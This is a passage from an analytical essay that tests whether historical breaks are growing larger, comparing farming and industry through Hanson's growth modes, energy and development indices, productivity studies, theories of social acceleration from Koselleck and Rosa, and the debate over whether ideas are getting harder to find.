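*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 2000) describes two million years of world output as three growth modes, hunting, farming and industry. A growth mode is an era in which the economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate. For comparison, Hanson adds the growth of the largest animal brains over the past 550 million years, although this is not growth in output. The doubling times below come from Hanson's preferred model. Dividing each one by the next gives the speed-up.

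| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 |

The speed-ups don't get larger with each break. The latest of the three is the smallest, though all are within a factor of two of each other, which is close given how rough the early data are.

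If the next mode brings one of these three speed-ups, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's illustration, such a mode first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047, unless it hit some limit, the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. This still would not be a meta-break on the departure reading, because the earlier speed-ups give reason to expect one of this size, or on the trend reading, because it would be about as large as they were. A departure would need a speed-up well outside the past range, such as a factor of 1,000, which would cut a doubling time of 6.3 years to about two days.

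The answer changes if a break's size is the number of percentage points it adds to the growth rate. In Hanson's model, output grows by about 0.0003% a year under hunting, 0.08% under farming and 11% under industry. Farming added less than a tenth of a percentage point, and industry added almost eleven. These figures support Rundle's claim when he measures the increase in percentage points, but contradict it when he measures it as a ratio.

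### How firm the ratios are

The 6.3-year doubling time for industry is not one that the world economy has ever sustained. It comes from the way Hanson joins an old mode, x, to a new one, y:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When a is 1, output is the sum of the two. The switch is sudden when a is large and very gradual when a is near zero. The best-fitting value of a is 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour. It is 0.094 for the change to industry, which helped farming and drew on the workers farming released.

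The growth rate of C is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. The weights are equal when the new mode catches up with the old, in 2020 according to the model. Growth should then have been about half the new mode's 11%, for a doubling time of roughly 12.5 years. Actual growth around 2020 was about 3%, a doubling time of 23 years. If 23 years is used as industry's doubling time, the speed-up over farming is 40 times instead of 144.

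Hanson also tried a simple sum of exponentials. He needed four, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that he found hard to interpret. Fitted only to data up to 1900, this version predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, while the preferred model predicted 22-fold. But it only narrows the next mode's possible doubling time to between about 18 days and four years. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), where he first announced the idea online, Hanson gave a range of one month to four years.

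The hunting figure is weaker still. Hanson relies on genetic evidence for a population of about 10,000 two million years ago. DeLong's *WEEK 2* (2026), notes for a graduate course in economic history, instead starts with 10,000 foragers 75,000 years ago. If their numbers grew to about four million by 10,000 BC, they doubled roughly every 7,300 years. Farming would then have sped up growth only eightfold, and industry would be a much larger break. Whether the speed-ups rise or fall therefore depends on population estimates for the period before 10,000 BC, which Hanson himself has complained about, according to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*.

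### Better ways to spread innovations

Hanson returned to the subject in *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, published on Overcoming Bias in October 2022. He uses "meta-innovation" to mean an improvement in how people, or living things generally, try new things and spread the better ones. He thinks ordinary innovation arrives in many small pieces that add up to steady growth, while almost all meta-innovation has arrived in four huge lumps.

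The first was natural selection, which raised the rate of innovation from practically nothing. The others were human culture, farming and industry. The post's rounder doubling times (30 million years for brains, then 250,000, 1,000 and 15 years) imply that these three sped up growth by factors of about 120, 250 and 67, so the latest speedup is again the smallest.

Hanson suggests that all four lumps came from better ways to spread innovations rather than create them. Natural selection spreads them through reproduction, and culture spreads them when people copy one another. He thinks farming may have made people numerous and settled enough to join separate groups into one network of long-distance trade, travel and conquest. He is least sure about the cause of industry, but his guess is the rise of science in Europe, where distant experts shared techniques in mathematics and Latin. A commenter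 objected that copying also creates innovations, since copies vary and people choose among them, so it is hard to credit the spread of innovations alone.

None of these causes is a reason to expect each lump to be larger than the last. Hanson expects at least one more within about 150 years, and says another factor of sixty "doesn't seem crazy". He notes that innovation now continues "at a pretty steady rate", which suggests to him that there has been little recent meta-innovation. Sex, language, writing, and electronic computing and communication did not change the growth rate when they appeared, though they may have helped make later changes possible. By this measure, the internet, which Rundle includes in his possible meta-break, has not yet been a break.

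### Energy use and social development

The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson compares the complexity of stars, animals and societies by their energy rate density, the energy that flows through each gram of a system every second. The Sun's is about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, and a human body's is about 2. For societies, Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, divides the energy people use by their total body weight. Converted to watts per kilogram, his estimates are 3 for hunter-gatherers, 10 for early farmers, 50 for industrial societies and 200 for the most developed countries today.

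The successive ratios are 3.3, 5 and 4, which show no clear trend, but the amounts added grow each time, from 7 to 40 to 150. The last step is incomplete, because Chaisson puts today's world average at about 50, the same as his figure for the early industrialists.

Chaisson accepts that the rise has accelerated over billions of years, and he thinks a technological singularity, in the sense of a major evolutionary milestone, is near. But he calls it "neither more nor less significant than many other earlier singularities", such as the origin of life or language. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, considers this a powerful counterargument to predictions of a singularity, because Chaisson accepts acceleration but rejects discontinuity.

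Chaisson's conclusion is stronger than his argument for it. The many earlier milestones show that the next one would not be unique, but it could still be the largest. His similar ratios are better evidence, but they depend on energy rate density being a good measure of complexity. In a printed reply, Modis called the measure the best attempt he had seen, but objected that nobody would accept that a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal. He also suspected that the estimates for past societies involved subjective judgement.

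The historian Ian Morris built an index for human societies alone, combining energy use per person, the size of the largest city, the capacity to make war and information technology. Each counts for up to 250 points, with the maximum set by the leading region in 2000. He scores only the most developed part of the West and of the East at each date. The Western score rose about tenfold in the farming era, from about 5 points in 10,000 BC to about 50 in 1800, and about 18-fold in the industrial era, to 906 in 2000.

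More than half of the industrial gain comes from war-making and information technology, which together add almost 500 points after 1800 and almost none before. The two eras look much more alike on energy use alone. Morris estimates that it rose from about 5,000 kilocalories per person per day in 10,000 BC to 38,000 in 1800 and 230,000 in 2000, which is nearly eightfold growth in the farming era and sixfold in the industrial era. The industrial break is larger on the full index mainly because of how Morris chose and weighted its parts.

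Morris once extended the Western curve to about 5,000 points by 2100. That would add over four times as many points in a century as the West has gained since the Ice Age. But the score would multiply by 5.5, barely more than the 5.3 of the twentieth century, when it rose from 170 to 906. This is another forecast that looks spectacular but continues the existing trend.

### Living standards and productivity

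Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* collects measures of human well-being from 1000 BC to 2000. World income per person stayed between about $90 and $200 a year until 1800, in 1990 dollars, then rose to $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy probably changed by no more than about five years before industrialization and rose by about 36 years afterwards. Muehlhauser concludes that no other transition in recorded history was nearly as large, but cautions that the Industrial Revolution may not have been the main cause of these gains.

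His data begin thousands of years after farming did, so we can't use them to compare the two breaks directly. But farming probably made life worse at first. DeLong writes that people who gave up hunting and gathering for grain became "shorter, sicker, and more unequal". Cold Takes suggests that the shift to settled, unequal societies lowered the average person's quality of life without immediately giving much in return. In their effect on quality of life, the two breaks differ in direction as well as size. Rundle expects LLMs to harm social well-being, such as trust and the quality of relationships, but Muehlhauser found no long-run data on that or on happiness.

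Even the Industrial Revolution looks less like a single break up close. In England, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, date the start of productivity growth to 1600, some 160 years before the usual starting date for industry. They begin with a simple equation for wages on a fixed amount of land:

w = φ + a − αl.

Here w, l and a are the logarithms of real wages, the number of workers and productivity, and φ is a constant. The parameter α measures how far wages fall when more people share the land. The plagues of the fourteenth century make it possible to estimate α because they killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages.

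Between 1300 and 1450 England's population halved and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, wages would have been higher for the same number of people. Later in the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which implies that productivity was growing.

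Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. At these rates, it rose by almost half in the first two centuries of growth and by a little over a quarter in the fifty years after 1810. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking for causes near the start of this growth, such as printing and wider literacy, the Reformation, the decline of feudalism or the growth of trade.

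Bouscasse and colleagues would have found a much larger break in productivity around 1810 if they had assumed that land stayed as important as before. Steam engines burned coal, so producing energy no longer took up so much land, and a growing population put less pressure on wages. They count this shift away from land as a change in the structure of production and attribute much of the faster growth in output to it. The size of the break in productivity therefore depends on how much of the growth one attributes to that change.

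The estimates also changed between drafts. The version quoted in Marginal Revolution's *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021) had growth of 4% a decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. Another draft had 3% until 1760 and 6% afterwards. Growth begins in 1600 in all three versions, so the date of the first break is much firmer than the size of the second. In the published version, growth rose from zero to 2% a decade and then to 5%. The second break is therefore larger in percentage points, but smaller as a ratio, since 5% is 2.5 times 2% and any rise from zero is infinite.

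### Jumps in single technologies

On the departure reading, a break's size is how far the change lies above its earlier trend. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measured this in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* by counting how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived all at once. It found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress in at least one quantity.

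Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because they released more than a thousand times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives. Other cases include an Egyptian pyramid from about 2650 BC, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first transatlantic telegraph and the George Washington Bridge.

Large departures from a trend do occur, but they are a poor guide to historical breaks. The *Great Eastern* was far larger than any earlier ship but failed commercially, and nobody treats the bridge as the start of an era. To use this method for a meta-break, one would have to show a jump in a measure of a whole society's condition, such as output or energy use.

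### What two or three breaks can show

Farming and industry are the only two breaks that nearly all these writers accept, and which of the two is larger depends on the measure. The table shows how much each quantity multiplied at each break. The population figures are 4 million for 10,000 BC, 0.9 billion for 1800 and 8.2 billion for 2024.

| Quantity | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of output (Hanson) | 246 | 40 to 144 |
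| World population | 225 | 9 so far |
| Energy use per person (Morris) | 8 | 6 |
| Energy per kilogram (Chaisson) | 3.3 | 5 |
| Income per person (Muehlhauser) | little change | 33 |

Farming is the larger break on the first three measures and industry on the last two. If we count the amount added instead of the factor of increase, industry is larger on all five. The comparison is also uneven, because farming had nearly 12,000 years to take effect and industry has had under 300.

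Even if every measure agreed, two breaks would be weak evidence that breaks are getting larger. If the sizes of breaks had no pattern, the second would be larger than the first half the time. Three breaks would fall in rising order one time in six, and four would do so one time in 24. It therefore takes at least four breaks for the probability of a rising order by chance to drop below 5%. Hanson's three speed-ups are not in rising order, and one of them compares human populations with animal brains.

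Adding more breaks to the comparison is of limited help because historians disagree about which ones to count. *From the Paleolithic to the Present*, a history of happiness, counts three revolutions: one around 10,000 BC, one in the first millennium BC, when several of the major religions and philosophies took shape, and one in the eighteenth century, when people came to expect happiness in this life. An essay from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, picks out the Black Death and the Second Industrial Revolution of the late nineteenth century as the clearest cases of deep change within a single lifetime. It compares two invented Americans, one who lived from 1865 to 1945 and one from 1945 to 2025, and argues that the first saw the basic structure of life change far more. These examples were chosen to make the point, but the second lifetime did include the arrival of both the computer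 and the internet. If the comparison is fair, breaks have recently become smaller.

### Reach and irreversibility

A defender of Rundle can drop the claim about ratios and still hold that breaks now reach further. Farming took thousands of years to spread, while industry reached most of the world within two centuries. In *Ian Morris on whether deep history says we're heading for an intelligence explosion*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, Morris describes early human history as tens of thousands of local experiments that have gradually become a single global one.

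This trend is real, and it fits Rundle's word "comprehensive" better than any of the measures above. But a break can't affect more than everyone, and industry has already changed nearly everyone's life, if only through trade, medicine and climate. The next break could be faster, by reaching everyone sooner, without being much larger in this sense.

The argument from irreversibility could still become stronger. Morris cites Sungir, a site northeast of Moscow where hunter-gatherers buried their dead with thousands of carved beads around 32,000 BC. The burials suggest chiefs and inherited rank, but that way of life ended there and never returned. When the states of the eastern Mediterranean collapsed around 1200 BC, recovery took centuries. Morris says later collapses have been more abrupt and have lowered his index by more points, but that societies have recovered faster because no collapse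 has covered the whole planet. If everyone belonged to one system, a collapse might leave no unaffected region from which to recover.

Earlier breaks were hard to reverse too. Once farming fed hundreds of millions of people, most of them would have starved if their societies had gone back to foraging. Now, however, a failure could be both global and final. Morris considers nuclear war the greatest threat of this kind, and the weapons that make it possible date from 1945. This is the defender's best case for a break in scale, since the possibility of ending human history differs in kind from anything farming or steam made possible. But this case rests on what could happen, and the change it describes came about 80 years before Rundle's essay.

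## Acceleration as historians and sociologists describe it

Historians and sociologists have also studied how people experience acceleration, which figures for output, population and energy use don't capture. They ask separately whether change is getting faster, whether people feel that it is, and whether institutions can absorb it.

The French historian Daniel Halévy published an early work on the subject, *Essai sur l'accélération de l'histoire*, in 1948. More recently, Olivier Remaud, of the École des Hautes Études en Sciences Sociales in Paris, has called the acceleration of history "a matter of beliefs". He argues that people may accept that the present is changing in a new way, but still have to fit this belief to the ones they already hold.

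### Experience and expectation

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck gave the best-known account of how the belief arose. In an essay in his book *Futures Past*, he distinguishes the "space of experience", which is the past as people remember and use it, from the "horizon of expectation", which is the future as they hope for it, fear it or plan for it. He argues that the two moved further and further apart in modern Europe. People came to see their own age as new when they began to expect things that nothing in the past had prepared them for.

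Around 1800, peasants made up as much as 80% of the population in many parts of Europe. They learned their skills from their parents and expected their children to live as they had. New techniques spread so slowly that people could adopt them without discarding what they knew. Christians expected something entirely new, the end of the world, but each failed prophecy made the next one seem more likely. Several generations usually passed between failed prophecies, so the expectation never conflicted with everyday experience.

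As people came to believe in progress, they began to hope for a better future in this world, and this changed how they thought about forecasting. Machiavelli had advised anyone who wanted to foresee the future to study the past, because things stay much the same. Kant thought that a prediction that only repeated the past didn't count as a forecast, because the future ought to be better. Then the French Revolution made rapid change an everyday experience. The poet and politician Lamartine wrote in 1851 that he had lived under eight systems of rule and ten governments since 1790. The publisher Friedrich Perthes observed that the grandfathers, fathers and sons then alive belonged to the incompatible worlds of 1750, 1789 and 1815.

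Perthes's remark suggests a threshold at the length of a generation, perhaps 25 to 30 years. Parents' knowledge is a good guide for their children while a way of life lasts much longer than that, but much of it is out of date once the way of life changes within a generation. The quantity that changes is the number of years for which practical knowledge stays useful. One could test for the new property separately, by asking whether children still follow their parents' trades and advice. This quantity-to-quality claim is more workable than most of the philosophers' examples. But a society that keeps accelerating crosses the threshold only once, and on Koselleck's dates Europe had crossed it by about 1815, so crossing it can't be what sets the present apart.

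Koselleck also describes modern political ideas with the formula "The lesser the experience, the greater the expectation". Communism attracted its largest hopes before anyone had lived in a communist society. If the same is true of technologies, people will expect most from the ones they know least about, and we can infer little from their expectations about the size of the coming break. Koselleck thought the gap between experience and expectation might close again as people gained experience and became more cautious.

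He leaves open whether the widening gap belongs to "objective history" or only to "its subjective reflection". He returned to the problem in another essay, "Does History Accelerate?" (discussed in Consolati 2023, *Technology, Accelerated History, and the Plurality of Historical Times*), where he says that acceleration became a general principle of experience only after the French and Industrial Revolutions. Christians awaiting the apocalypse had expected God to cut time short, whereas technology let anyone notice acceleration in daily life.

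But Consolati quotes his remark that accelerated history "still remains a history that is not only modern". Some processes speed up while others continue at their older pace, and countries begin accelerating at different times. England industrialised first, followed by the United States, parts of Europe and finally Japan. He also thought that ecological and demographic limits would remain whatever engineers invented. On this view, several processes within history accelerate, but history as a whole has no single speed that could be plotted on a curve.

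### Three kinds of acceleration

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa starts from a similar doubt. Rosa (2013), in *What Is Social Acceleration?*, a chapter of his book *Social Acceleration*, rejects the common idea that "everything" is getting faster and distinguishes three processes:

- Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production. Top travel speeds rose from about 15 kilometres an hour to well over 1,000, and the journey from Europe to America fell from several weeks to about six hours.
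- The acceleration of social change means that people change jobs, partners, political loyalties and habits more often.
- The acceleration of the pace of life means that people do more in a day, by eating faster, resting less or doing two things at once.

Acceleration is easy to demonstrate in technology but not in social change. Rosa cites a popular comparison in which radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 years and the internet barely four. The world's population grew over this period, so 50 million was a smaller share of it by the time the internet spread. The starting date matters even more, because the internet took more than 25 years if we count from 1969, when its forerunner ARPANET began. Rosa himself says the case for faster social change is "not on solid ground", because sociologists have no agreed definition of social change and no rule for which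 innovations are fundamental. Compilers of turning-point lists also lack an agreed definition of what they are listing and a rule for which changes are fundamental.

Rosa takes his definition of accelerating social change from the philosopher Hermann Lübbe and also draws on Koselleck. The "present" is the period during which past experience remains a reliable guide to what will happen. Social change accelerates when this period shortens, which it may do at different rates in work, politics and family life. He speaks of an acceleration *of* society only when the present contracts, and classes faster trains and computers as accelerations *within* society.

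Rosa's definition turns Koselleck's question into something researchers could try to measure, but it partly merges what happens with what people feel, because it counts changes in expectations as social change. If people became less sure about the future while their work, families and politics stayed the same, he would still call it acceleration.

### Why faster machines don't free more time

Faster technology should leave people with more free time. The time an activity takes is

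time = quantity ÷ speed.

Time becomes scarcer only when the amount people do grows by a larger factor than the speed at which they do it. If an email takes half as long to write as a letter, but someone writes four times as many emails as they used to write letters, correspondence takes twice as long. Rosa believes that in modern society the amount grows faster than the speed on average, so he calls it an "acceleration society".

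His evidence includes a 1975 American survey of 2,406 people. Compared with people who didn't own the machines, owners of dishwashers spent one minute more at home each day, owners of washing machines spent four minutes more, and owners of vacuum cleaners spent one minute less. These differences are tiny, and larger families may have been more likely to buy the machines. Still, the figures suggest that people used most of the saved time to do more washing and cleaning.

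But these findings show only that quantity grew as fast as speed. John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey, who reported the survey, concluded that gains and losses of time roughly balanced, and they regarded the shortage of time as mostly a matter of perception. Under Rosa's formula, such a balance leaves the pace of life unchanged. He replies that people may fit more into the same hours by cooking and vacuuming at once, and that new devices create new things to do. Both are plausible but hard to detect in time-use surveys, so his claim about the pace of life has less support than his claim about technology.

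Rosa connects the three processes in a circle. New technology changes the conditions in which people live and work, and people have to do more to keep up. They then run short of time and want faster technology. When email brings a reply the same evening instead of two weeks later, for example, people start to expect quick replies and write more often. Rosa stresses that the technology makes the extra messages possible but does not force anyone to write them.

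A circle like this need not accelerate forever. If each round of speeding up causes another only half as large, the acceleration dies down, as the rumour did in the sparsely linked network. To tell whether a circle will run away or settle down, we need to know how strongly each process encourages the next.

Acceleration does not have to be exponential, though Rosa says it is when production is continuous. A factory that makes 10 machines in its first year, 20 in its second and 30 in its third is accelerating, but its total output grows roughly with the square of time. Even world population, Rosa's model case, grew hyperbolically rather than exponentially until about 1970.

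### What a feeling of acceleration can show

People get used to speed. Rosa describes the historian Wolfgang Schivelbusch's work on early railway passengers, who often fell ill from watching the landscape rush past. They gradually learned to look into the distance, and train travel now seems slow and restful. A passenger in 1840 and a motorway driver today could feel the same strain at very different speeds.

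People have complained about the pace of life in repeated waves since at least the eighteenth century. Rosa argues that the pace must have kept rising, because people would have got used to a fast pace if it had stayed the same. This is reasonable, but the complaints could also reflect a habit of comparing the present with an imagined calmer past, a habit Rosa himself finds throughout the modern period.

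Even if the complaints are accurate, they can't show that the latest wave is the largest. If change grows exponentially and doubles within a lifetime, a 70-year-old in 1850 and another in 2026 could both truthfully say that most of the change in history had happened in their lifetime.

### Movement without direction

Rosa considers a "frenetic standstill" one possible outcome of acceleration, and he does not conclude that faster change must lead to larger breaks. In such a standstill, fashions, jobs and devices turn over quickly while the deeper structures of society become rigid, and people no longer see change as leading anywhere. He regards this rigidity as part of acceleration itself.

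If such a condition is possible, speed alone is not evidence of a break. If workers changed employers every two years instead of every ten, but all still worked for wages under the same laws, the economy would not have changed in kind. Farming, by contrast, spread too slowly for most people to notice but changed almost everything about how they lived.

The weakness of the standstill idea is that someone has to decide which changes are essential. A critic of capitalism might call the last fifty years a standstill because private firms still employ most workers in rich countries, while a historian of the family might see a transformation in the same years. Almost any period could count as a standstill unless the theorist lists the essential structures beforehand.

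Rosa also argues that modern societies could change quickly because their laws, bureaucracies and career paths changed slowly, which made it sensible to plan and invest for the long term. He now thinks acceleration is wearing these institutions away, possibly including representative democracy, whose loss would be a historical break by any ordinary standard. Acceleration could therefore lead to either a standstill or a break, and we could not tell which to expect by measuring the speed of change.

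### A new subject with no past

The historical theorist Zoltán Boldizsár Simon makes the strongest case for treating the future as a different type of break. In *History Begins in the Future*, Simon (2018) argues that since the Enlightenment most people have thought of history as development, in which one subject passes through stages but remains itself, as when humanity becomes more educated or women gain the vote. Some expectations about technology don't fit this pattern. If machines came to outthink people, or people uploaded their minds to computers, the result would be a new subject with "no past condition from which it could unfold".

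In what Simon calls "unprecedented change", a new subject replaces the old one, and history becomes a series of such replacements. This is more than an interruption, after which the old subject can resume its development.

A rupture of this kind can't be read off a curve, because a curve follows a single quantity through time. The curve of world population, for example, gives the number of human beings at each date. If thinking machines appeared, the curve might rise, fall or continue as before, but no earlier point on it would represent the machines.

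Hanson uses a broader quantity, measuring the output of foragers, farmers and factories on a single scale, so his curve passes through each break. This makes the world economy the continuing subject and the breaks stages in its development, which is the older idea that Simon wants to replace. A writer who accepts Simon's account therefore can't use the long record of acceleration to support it. The writer also can't easily call the new break larger than farming or industry, because comparing their sizes requires a measure that applies to all three.

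A curve can, however, help to date a rupture when a separate theory predicts what will appear at a given threshold. For example, network theory predicts that a giant connected group will emerge once a population has formed enough links, and the curve of link growth is needed only to predict when that will happen.

Simon's account conflicts with those of the French historian François Hartog and the German scholar Aleida Assmann. Hartog holds that Western societies have been absorbed in the present since the fall of the Berlin Wall, and Assmann that the future has lost much of its power over how people see the past. Simon answers that they look only at politics and overlook technology. He cites films such as *Her*, laboratory robots and public warnings about AI. These show that many people imagine a radically different future, but not that this has become the main way people think about history.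 He grants that hopes of ending poverty and winning equal rights, which follow the developmental pattern, are equally widespread.

Historians who look for precedents raise another difficulty. In *The History Manifesto*, Jo Guldi and David Armitage describe a debate over whether human effects on the climate began with the steam engine, with early farming or with hunters about 11,000 years ago. Others have traced ideas about robots back to medieval automata. Simon objects that such histories make the new seem familiar and weaken the case for urgent action. That may be so, but it doesn't show that they are inaccurate. Even a thinking machine with a mind unlike any before it would have a past in the work of the people who designed it.

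Simon's solution is to understand an unprecedented change by seeing the past as a series of unprecedented changes too. This creates a further problem, because the next change then belongs to a known class and is less surprising. Koselleck had made a related point when he argued that historians can recognise what is new only if they also know what lasts.

Simon uses "unprecedented" to describe how people perceive a change, and he says explicitly that he is not describing a property of the change itself. His theory can explain why someone like Rundle would experience the present as a meta-break, but it was never meant to show that the present is one.

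### Institutions that fall behind

The American foreign-policy writer Walter Russell Mead is more concerned with the damage acceleration does. In a 2023 essay on the Hudson Institute's website, he calls the accelerating rise of human powers the "Adams curve", a name that recalls Henry Adams's law of acceleration. He counts three great revolutions (Neolithic, Industrial and Information) and expects the last to be more sweeping than the Industrial. His claim is close to Rundle's, and it too relies on only two completed breaks.

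Mead also argues that statistics miss much of the current change. The average commuter in the New York area spent about 375 minutes a week travelling in 2019. If someone who works 40 hours a week produces the same amount at home, their output per hour of work and travel combined rises by 15.6%. Ordinary productivity figures leave out this real gain, but it is far from a revolution because it happens only once and equals about five years of economic growth at 3% a year.

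Mead's more original argument is that technology and society change at different speeds. Political parties, schools, courts and employment laws took shape before the internet, and he compares this to running 2020s software on 1990s computers. When the strain becomes too great, societies can break down. He attributes the Russian Revolution and the Nazi rise to power partly to the stress of rapid modernisation.

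This harm doesn't require acceleration. Suppose a technology advances by 3% a year while the institutions that govern it adapt at 2%. After 50 years the technology is 63% ahead, and after a century it is 165% ahead, although neither growth rate has changed. If the rates are 10% and 9%, the lead after 50 years is 58%, slightly less than at the slower rates. The lead depends mainly on the difference between the two rates. Schools and hospitals could likewise replace personal contact with something more abstract, as Rundle worries, through steady change that nobody corrects.

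Mead's historical examples are less convincing than the mechanism. Britain and the United States also industrialised and avoided the worst of these disasters, so the stress of industry can't be a sufficient explanation. He extends the argument to the genocides in Cambodia and Rwanda, two of the world's least industrial countries at the time, by including the global effects of industrialisation. An argument that broad could cover almost any modern catastrophe. A fair test would measure the lag in many countries beforehand and see whether those with the largest lags later suffered most.

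Mead and Rosa also disagree about what to do with slow institutions. Mead wants reforms that bring them up to date and rejects attempts to slow technology down. Rosa thinks their slowness helped make rapid progress possible, since few people would build a railway or prepare for a long career if the rules might change every year. If Rosa is right, institutions that adapted as quickly as technology would remove the lag but also much of the stability that long-term investment depends on.

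## The limits of extrapolating technological progress

Rundle measures the growing power of machines in operations per second and expects social change to have grown with it. But a technical quantity can grow enormously while its effect on people's lives barely changes.

*Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating—Because You’ve Been Watching Too Many TED Talks*, an article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, argues that a computer twice as fast is only a little more valuable. Suppose a piece of research takes ten hours, with eight spent thinking and writing and two spent waiting for a computer. Doubling the computer's speed cuts the total to nine hours, and the next doubling cuts it to eight and a half. After 25 doublings, the computer is more than 33 million times faster, but the work still takes eight hours.

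Faster computers can make new kinds of work possible as well as speed up existing work. Nobody could have trained an LLM on the computers of 1990, however long they were willing to wait. The social effect of faster computers therefore depends on particular thresholds, and the growth curve for computing speed doesn't show where they are or how much they matter.

### Different curves over the same decades

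What an extrapolation predicts depends largely on the quantity chosen. The chip and research figures below come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), and the patent figure comes from ITIF. The figures for output per hour are official American statistics reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

| Quantity | Period | Approximate doubling time |
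|---|---|---|
| Chip density | since the early 1970s | 2 years |
| Researchers needed to double chip density | since the early 1970s | 10 years |
| US research effort | since the 1930s | 16 years |
| US patents | 2006–2015 | 18 years |
| US output per hour | 2007–2019 | 47 years |
| US output per hour | 2019–2026 | 32 years |

Extending the trend in chip density for 20 years gives a thousandfold increase, while extending the latest trend in output per hour for as long gives an increase of about 55%. Both trends are exponential, and they describe the same country in overlapping periods.

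ITIF treats patent growth of "just" 3.8% a year as evidence against acceleration. A steady rate is not acceleration, but 3.8% is not slow, since output per hour was growing less than half as fast.

Output per hour is a better measure of social change than chip density, because it counts what people produce and buy. It still misses a great deal, including free services, better health and the loss of human company that worries Rundle. No quantity in the table could confirm or refute his argument about that loss.

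### More researchers for each doubling

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping this up now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They define research productivity by

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

If transistor density grows at the same rate with 18 times as many researchers, research productivity must have fallen to one-eighteenth of its earlier level. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that higher pay doesn't count as more research.

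Like chip research, research on crop yields and medicine has become less productive. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has increased 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Together, these estimates imply that growth is now 23/41, or about 56%, of its 1930s rate, despite the much larger research effort.

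Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an earlier draft, objects that this definition treats exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, a chip holds about 33 million times as many transistors as at the start, so the next doubling must add about 33 million times as many as the first did. It's no surprise that this takes more people. If we count transistors added per researcher instead of percentage growth, research productivity has risen almost two-million-fold.

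The objection is right about the arithmetic, and whether industry was a larger break than farming also depended on the choice between percentages and amounts. But the objection doesn't support extrapolating exponential growth. An exponential forecast assumes a constant percentage growth rate, and the number of researchers needed to sustain that rate has been doubling about every ten years. The number of human researchers can't keep doubling indefinitely because, as Price argued when he predicted a ceiling for science, there would eventually be more scientists than people.

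*Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a post on the Progress Forum, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that people also get better at finding them. It treats acceleration as the long-term pattern and the recent slowdown as an aberration, which implies that the improvement usually outpaces the growing difficulty. The framework is sensible, since growth depends on the balance between the two. But the evidence for acceleration before industrialization is weak, and much of the past improvement came from population growth, which no longer follows automatically from higher output. Whether AI systems could supply the missing researchers is a separate question.

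### Whether ideas or their effects have shrunk

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues challenge the usual reading of these figures in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026). They followed American firms' patents over 45 years and found that the average number of patents per unit of research input had risen. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per hour, and this relationship stayed fairly steady, but the growth not explained by patents declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests a similar explanation, that new ideas may have become harder to sell.

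However, firms could get more patents by dividing their work into smaller pieces. The steady link between patents and productivity is evidence against such splitting, because the link should have weakened if patents had become trivial. Still, patent counts don't measure the size of each idea.

Researchers have tried to measure that with a disruption index. For a given paper, let i be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its sources, j the number that cite both, and k the number that cite only its sources. Then

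disruption = (i − j)/(i + j + k).

The index runs from −1 to 1. A paper scores 0.4 if six later papers cite only it, two cite both it and its sources, and two cite only its sources. A high score suggests that the paper replaced earlier work, and a low score suggests that it built on that work. According to *Below the Surface* (2026), the average score fell by about 90% for papers from 1945 to 2010 and by about 80% for patents from 1980 to 2010.

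Critics suspect that part of the decline comes from errors in the data. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, j and k are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as long as it has been cited. Missing references are more common for older papers, so they would make the past look more disruptive than it was.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, collected 105 studies and found that most report a decline in disruptiveness. Three of the five authors published the best-known version of the original finding, so they aren't neutral. But some of the studies don't use citations. One analyzed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Disruption has risen in some fields, such as fetal surgery, and a study of papers from 1995 to 2015 found no clear trend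 after controlling for other factors.

One study that Wu and colleagues list covers 41 million papers. It finds that the share with a disruption score above zero fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that is right, science has grown enormously without producing major departures any faster. The falling average would then be compatible with steady progress, but the unchanged number of highly disruptive papers would conflict with Rundle's expectation that breaks become more frequent as research grows.

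*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) identifies at least five ways of measuring research productivity and notes that they do not move together. For example, publications per researcher have risen sharply, while growth per researcher has fallen.

### The special century

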